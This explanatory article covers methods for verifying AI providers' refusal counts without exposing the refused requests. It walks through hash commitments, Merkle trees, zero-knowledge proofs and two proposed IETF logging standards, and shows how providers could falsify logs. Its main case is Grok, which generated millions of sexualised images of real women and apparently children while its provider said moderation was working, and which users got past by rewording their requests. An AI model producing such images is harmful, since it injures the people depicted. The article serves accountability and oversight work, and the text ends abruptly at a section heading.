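# Verifying AI refusal counts without revealing the blocked requests

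## What it takes to check a count of secret events

Companies that run AI systems, or *providers*, refuse some requests, such as those for something illegal, dangerous or against company policy. Either the model declines or a separate filter blocks the request. A provider can publish a *refusal count*, which is the number of requests it records as refused in a stated period, overall or by category. Verifying that count means giving someone outside the company grounds to believe it while keeping the requests private. Most of the methods come from cryptography, and several were developed for other secret records, such as sealed court orders and the accounts of cryptocurrency exchanges.

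Outsiders currently have to rely mostly on the provider's word about what its AI refused. In *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, an individual proposal for an internet standard, Kamimura (2026) observes that a refusal typically leaves no record that outsiders can inspect. The proposal's motivating example is the Grok case of January 2026, in which an AI system produced harmful images on a large scale while its provider maintained that moderation was working. The lack of records also hurts an honest provider, which cannot show an auditor that it refused a particular request.

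### Who holds the log, and who may not read it

The provider's log is in effect a table with one row per request and columns for the time, the user's account, the text of the request and the outcome. The provider writes every row and stores the table. The *verifier* is anyone outside the provider who checks the count, such as a regulator, auditor, researcher or user.

A verifier could count the refusals directly from the table, but would then see the requests themselves. People type medical histories and unreleased product plans into chat systems, and the refused requests in particular are likely to include material that nobody should circulate. Giving the verifier a copy also creates another place from which the logs could leak. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites a database that the AI company DeepSeek left open to the public without a login, containing over a million log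 entries, including chat histories.

The provider also has to keep secret how its filter works, because anyone who could see which wordings it blocked and which it let through would have a good start on getting past it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem with sealed surveillance orders in US courts. Its design treats the public as an adversary, because the public includes criminals who would like to learn how investigations proceed. It also assumes that the technology companies that receive the orders may be dishonest, and does not rely on the totals they publish (Google, for instance, reported 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016). Both assumptions seem right for refusal counts.

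Different verifiers can appropriately have different levels of access. A regulator with legal powers might read some refused prompts without needing users' names, while a member of the public should get little more than the totals. Even a table with its text removed reveals some information. Kamimura warns that timestamps reveal patterns of activity and that session identifiers link one request to another.

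A verifier could also ignore the log and send trial requests to the system. This is worth doing, but it only measures how the filter treats trial requests, which may differ from how it treats real ones. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved one way under audit conditions and another way in production. Even if the system treats trial and real requests alike, a verifier cannot use trials to determine how many real requests the system refused in a given period.

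### Five ways for a count to be false

Suppose a provider logs 1,000,000 requests in one day. It answers 988,000, refuses 11,500 (1.15 per cent), and fails on 500 because of an error. These are the true figures, but the provider may prefer a higher refusal count after a scandal over harmful output, to look vigilant, or a lower one if it is accused of censoring its users.

*Omission* is leaving a request out of the log. If the provider drops 1,500 of the refused requests, it logs 998,500 requests and a refusal count of 10,000. It can also drop answered requests, such as harmful ones the filter should have caught. The refusal count stays at 11,500, which is correct, but the filter's failures are missing from the log.

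*Padding* is the opposite, and means adding invented requests. If 3,500 of them are recorded as refused, the count rises to 15,000. The provider doesn't need to forge these refusals, because an employee's script can send 3,500 plainly forbidden prompts to the company's own system and the filter will refuse them.

*Mislabelling* means recording a false outcome for a real request. Recording 1,000 answered requests as refused raises the count from 11,500 to 12,500. A provider may also be tempted to count errors as refusals, because a crashed request produces no output, just like a refused one. If it counts all 500 errors this way, it reports 12,000 refusals. Kamimura keeps errors in a separate category because a system failure is not a decision to enforce a policy.

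*Rewriting* means changing records after they have been logged. For example, the log is accurate at midnight, but a week later, after a newspaper reports on some harmful answers, the provider changes 300 old records from "answered" to "refused". *Equivocation* means giving different people different versions of the log, which can leave the original unchanged. The provider might give the regulator the true log, with 11,500 refusals, and give a researcher who studies censorship a version with 8,000. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, acknowledges that a log can defeat its auditing methods by showing different views to different clients, and that without further safeguards users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

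| State of the log | Requests | Answered | Refused | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True record of the day | 1,000,000 | 988,000 | 11,500 | 500 |
| Omission of 1,500 refused requests | 998,500 | 988,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Padding with 3,500 invented refusals | 1,003,500 | 988,000 | 15,000 | 500 |
| Mislabelling of 1,000 answered requests | 1,000,000 | 987,000 | 12,500 | 500 |
| Rewriting of 300 records a week later | 1,000,000 | 987,700 | 11,800 | 500 |
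| Equivocation: the researcher's version | 1,000,000 | 991,500 | 8,000 | 500 |
| Omission of 1,500 answered requests plus padding with 1,500 refusals | 1,000,000 | 986,500 | 13,000 | 500 |

An honest log of N requests satisfies N = A + R + E, where A, R and E are the numbers of answered, refused and failed requests. Kamimura proposes this equation as a test that each logged request has exactly one outcome. The test catches a request with no outcome or with two, but it misses refusals that are deleted or invented along with their records. Deleting k refusals gives N − k = A + (R − k) + E, and adding j invented ones gives N + j = A + (R + j) + E. Both equations hold whenever the original does. Kamimura says explicitly that deleting a request together with its outcome leaves the equation intact.

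In the last row of the table, the provider replaces 1,500 answered requests with 1,500 invented refusals, so the total is still 1,000,000. This is harder to detect, because even a verifier who knew the true number of requests from an independent source, such as billing records or network traffic, would find nothing wrong with the total.

### The basic tools

Some of the cryptographic tools prevent anyone from changing a record unnoticed, and the others let a person check a fact about a record without reading it.

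A *hash function* turns data of almost any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a family of these functions. The most familiar, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. NIST calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. A verifier who holds only a file's hash can therefore tell whether a file the provider produces later is the same one or an altered one.

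A *digital signature* ties a statement to whoever made it. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer creates signatures with a private key that only they know, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. If the provider signs "refused today: 11,500" and somebody changes the figure to 15,000, the check fails. The provider cannot plausibly disown the original either, because nobody else could have signed it. A signature doesn't show that the count is true, but it can help expose equivocation, where the provider gives different people different counts. If one person holds a signed 11,500 and another holds a signed 8,000 for the same day, they can prove the provider contradicted itself, but only if they compare the two statements.

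A *commitment* is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, and that its maker can later open to show what it fixed. Frankle and colleagues give the two properties it needs. It must be *hiding*, so that the value reveals nothing about the data, and *binding*, so that its maker can open it in only one way. A bare hash of the outcome would be binding and would hide nothing, since a log has only three possible outcomes and anyone can hash all three and compare. So the provider first draws a *nonce*, a random value, and hashes the two together:

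C = H(nonce ‖ "refused")

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The provider publishes C. To open it, the provider reveals the nonce and the word "refused", and the verifier recomputes the hash. To open the same C as "answered", the provider would need another nonce whose combination with "answered" has the same digest, and finding one would mean finding two messages with one digest, which is infeasible. (The nonce has a fixed length, so that nobody can argue about where it ends and the message begins.)

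How well this hides the outcome depends on the nonce. With a four-digit nonce, there are 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 combinations, which a computer can try in a fraction of a second. With a random 256-bit nonce, there are 2^256 combinations for each outcome, which makes the search infeasible. Even then, the hiding relies on the assumptions that the hash function's digests look random and that the attacker's computing power is limited. Frankle and colleagues point to another construction, the Pedersen commitment, which hides the content perfectly, so no amount of computing power can extract it. They consider this guarantee worthwhile where a leak would be catastrophic or the secret must last into the distant future, although the construction is usually less efficient.

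A million separate commitments are awkward to publish and compare. A *Merkle tree* condenses them into one value. Take four records, with commitments C1 to C4, and suppose that the second is the refusal. Following the definition that Laurie and colleagues use, the provider hashes each commitment to get a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results:

- L1 = H(0 ‖ C1), L2 = H(0 ‖ C2), L3 = H(0 ‖ C3), L4 = H(0 ‖ C4)
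- P = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2), Q = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
- root = H(1 ‖ P ‖ Q)

If the provider later swaps C2 for a commitment to "answered", L2 changes, which in turn changes P and the *root*. Signing and publishing the root therefore commits the provider to all four records.

The 0 and 1 at the front matter for the count because, without them, a provider could present the string L1 ‖ L2 as a single record and L3 ‖ L4 as another. Those two "records" would hash to P and Q and produce the same root, so one root would fit both a log of four requests and a log of two. With the prefixes, the hash of a record can never match a hash that joins two others.

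To show that the refusal is in the tree, the provider sends the verifier C2 and an *inclusion proof*, here L1 and Q. The verifier computes L2 from C2, then P from L1 and L2, then the root from P and Q, and compares it with the published root. The provider never sends C1, C3 or C4. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, so the example's million requests (just under 2^20) require at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* reports a 3 KB proof from a prototype with a log of 80 million events, where an older design that chained each record to the previous one could require 800 MB. A similar list of hashes, the *consistency proof*, shows that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged.

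The log's operator can also issue a *receipt*, a signed statement that a record is in the log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a general standard for such logs by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, requires receipts to support inclusion proofs, so that the holder can check a receipt without contacting the operator again.

None of this gives the verifier a count yet. An inclusion proof covers only one record, and the 256-bit root doesn't show a total. To learn that the tree contains exactly one refusal, the verifier would have to see all four commitments opened, which would also reveal which request was refused.

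### Proving a total without opening the records

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In the earlier example, one of the four commitments is to "refused" and three are to "not refused", and the provider claims that there is exactly one refusal. All four are Pedersen commitments, which let the provider give each one a fresh nonce without changing its content.

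The provider makes a refreshed copy of each commitment, shuffles the four copies and sends them to the verifier, who tosses a coin. On heads, the provider opens all four copies, and the verifier sees one refusal and three non-refusals in a scrambled order. On tails, the provider reveals the shuffle and the changes to the nonces without opening any copies, and the verifier confirms that the copies are the four originals rearranged. They then repeat the process with new copies and a new shuffle.

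Suppose a provider claims one refusal but its commitments contain two. Before each coin flip, it can prepare either honest copies, which pass only on tails, or four made-up commitments containing one refusal, which pass only on heads. It cannot prepare for both outcomes, so it has a one-half chance of failing each round. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

Frankle and colleagues list three requirements, all of which the coin game meets. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can always prove a true statement, and the honest provider passes on both heads and tails. *Soundness* means that a false statement is rejected, except with a small probability, which in the coin game is at most halved with every round. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. On heads the verifier sees the outcomes without their links to the original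 requests, and on tails it sees the links without the outcomes. Formally, the prover convinces the verifier that, for a public input x (the four commitments and the claimed number), there is a secret w (the outcomes and the nonces) that fits x under a given rule. Cryptographers call a protocol an argument instead of a proof if its soundness holds only against a prover with limited computing power. The coin game is strictly an argument, because Pedersen commitments are binding only against such a prover.

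Tossing coins over a million records would be impractical, so practical systems use compact proofs that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. These proofs give the same kind of guarantee as the coin tosses. Frankle and colleagues built their system on a family of them called SNARKs.

### The log and the day it describes

All of these tools together would not expose the dishonest provider in the last row of the table, which left out 1,500 answered requests and invented 1,500 refusals. The provider can commit to every record in its log, build the tree, sign and publish the root, and prove in zero knowledge that the records under that root include exactly 13,000 refusals. The system refused only 11,500 requests that day, but the proof is still valid. Soundness has not failed, because the statement is about the log, and the log does contain 13,000 refusals.

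Proving what a log contains does not prove that the log matches what happened, as the designers of these systems acknowledge. Frankle and colleagues write that technology alone cannot enforce this match in any scheme based on records, and most of their analysis assumes that the parties log correctly. Kamimura states that the proposed refusal records cannot expose an AI system that bypasses logging altogether. Birkholz and colleagues claim that transparency holds dishonest parties accountable for what they have signed, which does not prevent the dishonesty.

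A published root can therefore expose only two of the five kinds of falsehood. Rewriting and equivocation involve records that already exist, so verifiers can detect them if they keep their copies and compare them. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log nobody examines gives no protection. Omission, padding and mislabelling happen during or before recording, so the log is already false when it is hashed.

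A second witness can help show whether a log is complete and accurate. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the clients who produce events are separate from the logger who stores them. Clients receive a signed commitment after each entry and pass it to auditors, so the logger cannot quietly drop the entry later. A refusal log lacks this separation because the provider both makes the decision and records it, and the only other party who saw the event is the user. Frankle and colleagues rely on a second witness for surveillance, where the police agency and the company each see what the other does and can report false logging to a judge. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the two collude. With AI refusals, something close to collusion can arise without any agreement. Users who received an answer might complain if they saw their request logged as refused, but those who asked for forbidden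 material and got it have good reason to keep quiet, and theirs are the requests a provider would most like to leave out.

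## The Grok image case and the refusal figures companies publish

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking the account to alter photographs of real women and children, often to remove their clothes, and it posted the results publicly. Outsiders could count the pictures but not the requests Grok had refused, which is why two proposed internet standards for refusal records cite the case.

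### How outsiders counted the images

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The New York Times took the total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. The newspaper ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to classify whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by eye. It estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

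The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over eleven days and classified them with the help of AI. It found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, and 101 that probably showed children. Scaling these counts up to all the images gives estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

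The second number is much less exact than it looks. A count of 101 in a random sample has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 20 either way, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images of children. Any mistakes by the classifier would add to that uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, nevertheless writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which treats the central estimate as a minimum. "Child sexual abuse" is also a narrower category than the one CCDH used, which counted people in swimwear as sexualised.

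Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 41 and 65 per cent too. The Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative, while CCDH counted men, women and children. A third group, the European non-profit AI Forensics, looked for "minimal attire" in about 20,000 images from the week around New Year. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), puts the share at 53 per cent, and 81 per cent of the people in those images appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 43 per cent, close to the Times's figure. One outlier was the detection company Copyleaks, cited in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, which saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute.

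*Why We Need Cryptographic Proof of What AI Refused to Generate*, a post promoting a logging system, lists 4.4 million images, 41 per cent sexualised images of women and 2 per cent apparent minors as if they came from one measurement. The first two figures come from the Times. The 2 per cent comes from AI Forensics, which used Google's Gemini model to estimate the share of images showing anyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Applying it to 4.4 million would give 88,000 images, nearly four times CCDH's estimate for sexualised images of children.

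All these estimates cover public posts on X. Grok also has an app and a website, where people make images in private. The Mexican newspaper El Universal saw between 30 and 60 users a minute asking Grok to put women in bikinis. Its report, carried by Pulso as *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026), pointed out that nobody could count the private requests.

### What the company said it had changed

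On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Outsiders could check part of this. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January.

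This is good evidence that something had changed on X, but it doesn't show what. The measurement ended on the day of the announcement, so it cannot separate the effect of the new measures from that of the paywall introduced the week before. The share would also have fallen if users had stopped asking. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how many people asked and how many Grok refused.

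The restrictions also had gaps. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis after the announcement but still produced women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the app and website still allowed sexual content. In early February Reuters found that Grok went on making sexualised images even when the user warned that the subject had not consented, as NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* recounts. (SpaceX bought xAI that month and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

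By November the company was describing its safeguards in more detail. In a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, it said its classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after". Such a system makes up to two decisions on every request, and its operator could count both, but the statement gives no number for either.

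### Where the cases stand

The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Unlike researchers, Ofcom can require companies to answer formal requests for information accurately and completely, and can fine those that don't. However, Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service's creation of illegal images in this case, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in certain circumstances. The case therefore excluded private image-making, which outsiders found hardest to measure. In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated that month, lists the investigation as open, with no provisional finding.

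The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

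On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue, alleging that the company misled consumers about its safeguards. Both complaints draw heavily on press investigations, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. The company replies that the people who made this material worked aggressively to get round its protections.

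A reliable refusal log would help resolve that disagreement. The company's account would look plausible if most of the people who obtained such images had first been refused repeatedly, while the states' account would look much better if most had succeeded on their first request. The total number of refusals wouldn't be enough to settle the disagreement, because the order of the attempts matters.

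### The figures that providers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish refusal rates in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The developer typically sends the model a set of harmful prompts and reports how often it responds safely, then sends harmless prompts and reports how often it refuses by mistake. These rates come from tests and don't count refusals in live traffic. An outsider with access to the model can try other prompts, but can't repeat the developer's measurement without the same prompts and settings.

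Some companies publish figures on live use, such as the number of accounts they ban. Anthropic, for instance, reports banned accounts, appeals and reinstatements. Outsiders can't check these totals. They also can't work out the number of refusals from them, because one ban may follow a single request or several hundred.

Reports of suspected child exploitation are easier to check than refusal counts. US law requires online services to send them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline reporting system. The reports concern live activity, and NCMEC can count the ones it receives, so it can check a company's total independently. No outside party can do that for a refusal count. xAI sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 in part of 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*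 (2026).

But even a correct total can mislead. Silverman reports that, according to Oregon's complaint, fewer than 13,500 of the 135,000 reports were initially actionable because the rest lacked information investigators needed. NCMEC said in a statement quoted by The Record that many large companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* describes a later letter in which NCMEC told the Senate that reporting had improved significantly.

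A rise or fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Combined reports from xAI and X rose 88 per cent, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon treats the rise as evidence of poor safeguards. It could also reflect better detection, and the total includes reports from X that may have nothing to do with Grok. In a letter to NCMEC, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) tries to avoid this sort of confusion by asking for separate figures for different meanings of a "generative AI nexus", such as reports where a member of the public mentioned a chatbot and reports based on a flagged chat.

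These reports are not a record of refusals. A company may report users who obtained the image they asked for as well as users whose requests it blocked, and it does not have to report refused requests for sexual images of adults.

### What counts as a refusal

In the previous section's example, the provider refused 11,500 of the 1,000,000 requests it received in a day. We assumed there that everyone agrees on what a refusal is. Suppose the model declined 6,000 of those requests, one filter blocked 3,000 before they reached the model, and a second filter withheld 2,500 finished outputs. Most people would count all of these as refusals, but a provider could argue that the model complied with the last 2,500.

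Of the 988,000 answered requests, 7,500 are harder to classify because the users got a response, but arguably not what they had asked for. In 4,000 of these, the model answered part of the question and left out the dangerous part. In another 2,000, it supplied a safer version of what the user wanted, as Grok did when it replaced bikinis with leotards. The system sent the other 1,500 to a more cautious model, which answered them.

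Repeated attempts complicate the count again. Suppose 4,500 of the 11,500 refusals were users retrying requests the system had already refused them, leaving only 7,000 distinct requests. If users eventually got what they wanted in 1,200 of those cases by rewording the request, the system blocked the other 5,800.

| What the provider counts as a refusal | Count for the day | Share of 1,000,000 requests |
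|---|---|---|
| Distinct requests that the user never got answered | 5,800 | 0.58% |
| Distinct requests refused at least once | 7,000 | 0.70% |
| Every attempt that the model or a filter stopped | 11,500 | 1.15% |
| Every stopped attempt, plus partial answers, safer versions and hand-overs | 19,000 | 1.90% |

A provider can publish 19,000 to look vigilant, or 5,800 if it is accused of censorship, without falsifying any records. A cryptographic proof would confirm either number, so the provider has to fix the definition before the period begins and state it with the count. Some definitions also reduce privacy, because counting repeats only once requires linking requests from the same user.

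### Why a higher count is hard to interpret

Even under a fixed definition, the count combines two quantities:

R = sH + fB

Here H is the number of harmful requests and s is the share of them that the system refuses. B is the number of harmless requests and f is the share that it refuses needlessly. Suppose the day's traffic included 10,000 harmful requests, and the system refused 8,000 of them along with 3,500 harmless ones. This gives the familiar 11,500. The next day the count is 13,000, for one of three possible reasons:

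| Situation | Harmful requests | Harmful, refused | Harmful, let through | Harmless, refused | Refusal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original day | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 3,500 | 11,500 |
| Better filter | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 3,500 | 13,000 |
| More attacks, same filter | 11,875 | 9,500 | 2,375 | 3,500 | 13,000 |
| More needless refusals | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |

The better filter lets through only a quarter as many harmful requests as before. When attacks increase, more of them get through than on the original day, although the refusal count is the same 13,000. Publishing the total number of requests helps a little because it lets anyone calculate a rate, but all three explanations remain possible. To tell them apart, somebody has to judge whether the refused requests were harmful and how many harmful ones the system answered.

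Grok's traffic shows how flattering a raw count of refusals could have been. If Grok's account had refused a steady 5 per cent of image requests, and each of the others had produced one image, it would have refused about 16,000 requests in the nine days before the surge and about 232,000 in the next nine, the worst of the scandal. The company could truthfully have announced a fourteenfold increase in blocked requests while the account was posting sexualised images by the million.

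### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to record events automatically, and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. General chatbots and image generators aren't high-risk by default. The logging duty was due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, doesn't require a count of refused attempts.

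The DSA is closer to the subject because it requires platforms to publish figures on content moderation, and the largest ones to pay for independent audits every year. But it defines moderation as action against content that users provide. This clearly covers posts that X removes, but it may not cover pictures that Grok declines to make, since no user has posted anything.

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, with published selection rates for different groups, so there is some precedent for making a company publish audited statistics about an algorithm's decisions. None of these laws requires a provider to report how many requests its system refused.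 A regulator can demand the number in an investigation, and a court can order access to chat logs, but in both cases the evidence comes from the company's own records.

California has come closest with SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, without including users' personal information. This is a count of safety responses on live traffic, although a referral isn't necessarily a refusal, and operators do the counting themselves.

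## Two proposed internet standards for recording refusals

No law yet requires refusal counts, so the records behind them have no official format. Kamimura and Sabey have each proposed a format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Kamimura's proposal covers live requests to systems that generate content. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) covers the results of test attacks on software that controls AI agents.

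Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit and expire after six months. The IETF has endorsed neither. In the version of 24 October 2026, Kamimura reports no known implementation by an outside organisation. Kamimura's own VeritasChain Standards Organization has published a proof of concept but has not assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted evidence in the proposed format.

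### How a request becomes two records

Under Kamimura's proposal, the provider writes two records for every request. It must create the first, called ATTEMPT, before any safety check begins. When the system has finished with the request, the provider adds one outcome: DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for content it produced, or ERROR for a technical failure. The example day of 1,000,000 requests therefore needs 2,000,000 records. Each has a type, an identifier, a time and the name of the AI system, as well as these fields:

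| Record | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | Hash of the prompt, type of input | Hashes of uploaded images or other files, session, hashed user identity, model, policy |
| DENY | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Risk category, risk score, reason, whether a human reviewer was involved |
| GENERATE | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Hash of the output |
| ERROR | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Error code, error message |

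The provider signs each record and sends it to a *transparency service*, which enters it in a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The service follows SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a general architecture by Birkholz and colleagues that the IETF published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. The name reflects its main use, which is tracking software from supplier to user. To check a single refusal, a verifier confirms the signatures and receipts for both the ATTEMPT and the DENY, makes sure that the DENY contains the ATTEMPT's identifier, and compares the times.

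Signing takes little time or storage. *CAP-SRP* (2026), a programming guide to a companion specification, puts the speed at about 100,000 signatures a second on ordinary hardware, so a day's 2,000,000 signatures would take about 20 seconds. At 64 bytes each, they would take up 128 MB.

Deciding which outcome to record is harder. The model itself produced 6,000 of the 11,500 refusals in the example, typically by writing something like "I can't help with that". The software around the model handles this like any other generated text, so the provider needs a reliable way to recognise a refusal before it can log a DENY. The 2,500 finished outputs that a filter withheld arguably count as both GENERATE and DENY, because the system generated the content and also refused the request. The 4,000 partial answers have no category of their own and would presumably count as GENERATE.

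*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (Kamimura, 2026), the January version of the proposal, had a field that distinguished outright denials from warnings, escalations and quarantines. All four appeared inside DENY records, so a provider could have added to its refusal count by merely warning a user. The October version has no such field.

Counts by category are even less tightly defined. The category is optional, and Kamimura's list of 11 categories is only an example. A request to undress a teenager in a photograph could count as child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery, sexualisation of minors or a deepfake of a real person, but each record allows only one category. Two providers with identical traffic could therefore publish very different figures, both supported by valid records.

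### What the completeness rule catches

A verifier checks that the number of ATTEMPTs in the log equals the combined number of DENYs, GENERATEs and ERRORs. This is the equation from the first section, which Kamimura calls the *completeness invariant*. Each outcome must also refer to exactly one ATTEMPT, and no ATTEMPT may have more than one outcome. Verifiers have to check these rules themselves because the transparency service doesn't enforce them.

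| What the provider does | ATTEMPT | GENERATE | DENY | ERROR | Totals balance? | Records pair up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs honestly | 1,000,000 | 988,000 | 11,500 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes 1,500 DENYs only | 1,000,000 | 988,000 | 10,000 | 500 | No | No |
| Deletes 1,500 DENYs and their ATTEMPTs | 998,500 | 988,000 | 10,000 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Invents 3,500 DENYs only | 1,000,000 | 988,000 | 15,000 | 500 | No | No |
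| Sends itself 3,500 forbidden prompts | 1,003,500 | 988,000 | 15,000 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Records 1,000 answers as DENY | 1,000,000 | 987,000 | 12,500 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes 1,500 GENERATEs and enters 1,500 DENYs twice | 1,000,000 | 986,500 | 13,000 | 500 | Yes | No |

The rule detects tampering with one record of a pair, but not tampering with both. In the last row, the totals balance, but matching the identifiers shows that 1,500 ATTEMPTs have no outcome and another 1,500 have two.

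Registration makes the rule more useful against rewritten records. In the first section's example, the provider waited a week, then changed 300 records from "answered" to "refused". If an honest transparency service has already logged the 300 GENERATEs, the provider can't remove them. It can only add 300 DENYs, which gives each of those ATTEMPTs two outcomes.

An ATTEMPT with no outcome doesn't prove wrongdoing, since the request may be waiting for a human reviewer. Kamimura sets no deadline and only recommends that providers document the delays they expect. A provider could therefore leave embarrassing answers pending indefinitely, although the verifier would still see how many were pending.

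In the January version, Kamimura compared the attempts in a period with the outcomes in the same period plus a "grace period" for late ones. That test would fail on an honest log because the grace period would also let in outcomes from newer requests, almost 700 of them for a 60-second grace period at 1,000,000 requests a day. A verifier should instead select the ATTEMPTs made that day and use their identifiers to find the outcomes, whenever those arrived.

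### When the provider registers the records

The provider has to create the ATTEMPT before the safety check so that it can't log only the requests that turn out well. But until it registers the ATTEMPT with the transparency service, it could delete it after seeing the outcome, and the service would have no record of it. In January, Kamimura claimed that early logging prevents this kind of selection. The October version claims only that a verifier can see when a *registered* ATTEMPT has no outcome.

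The suggested registration times would let a provider see the filter's decision before choosing which attempts to register. Kamimura suggests registering records daily for voluntary use, within minutes for regulated companies, and within seconds for the highest level of assurance. A filter can decide much faster. In the January version's example, the DENY comes 50 milliseconds after the ATTEMPT. To prevent this selection, the provider would have to wait for the service's receipt before starting the safety check, as in the January version's worked example. Waiting would delay every request.

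Valid receipts don't show that a verifier has received all the records. Suppose the provider gives a researcher 8,000 refusals, each with its ATTEMPT and two genuine receipts, and holds back the other 3,500. Every receipt passes and the totals balance. The researcher can catch this by asking the transparency service how many of the provider's records it holds for the day. The service would report 2,000,000 records, which is 7,000 more than the provider handed over.

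*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a broader proposal that includes the refusal format, suggests that sequential identifiers could also reveal gaps. This works for records numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it doesn't work well for the UUIDv7 identifiers that Kamimura recommends. Those combine the time with random bits, so there is no "next" identifier and removing one leaves no visible gap.

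Verifiers also need to recount the records instead of relying on the provider's summary. The January version includes a sample summary with 145,000 attempts, 140,000 generated outputs, 4,500 denials and 500 errors. It marks the completeness rule as satisfied, and the outcomes do add up to the number of attempts. But it also gives the number of events as 150,000, when 145,000 attempts and 145,000 outcomes make 290,000. The numbers are only illustrative, but a real verifier should catch this kind of mistake.

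The software also needs checking. *CAP-SRP* includes code to verify a chain of records, but as printed, it would reject every unaltered chain. The code that creates a record calculates its hash before adding the field that holds the hash, while the code that verifies the record includes that field in the calculation, so the two hashes don't match.

None of this detects requests that the provider never logs. Kamimura acknowledges that the design also doesn't protect against collusion between the provider and the transparency service, and the draft doesn't require the two to be independent. To guard against a service that shows different logs to different people, Kamimura recommends that verifiers compare the signed roots they receive, and that providers use several services or publish the roots elsewhere. Attested hardware might make unlogged requests harder to hide, but Kamimura cautions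 that it wouldn't by itself establish that the provider logged every request.

### Guessing a prompt from its hash

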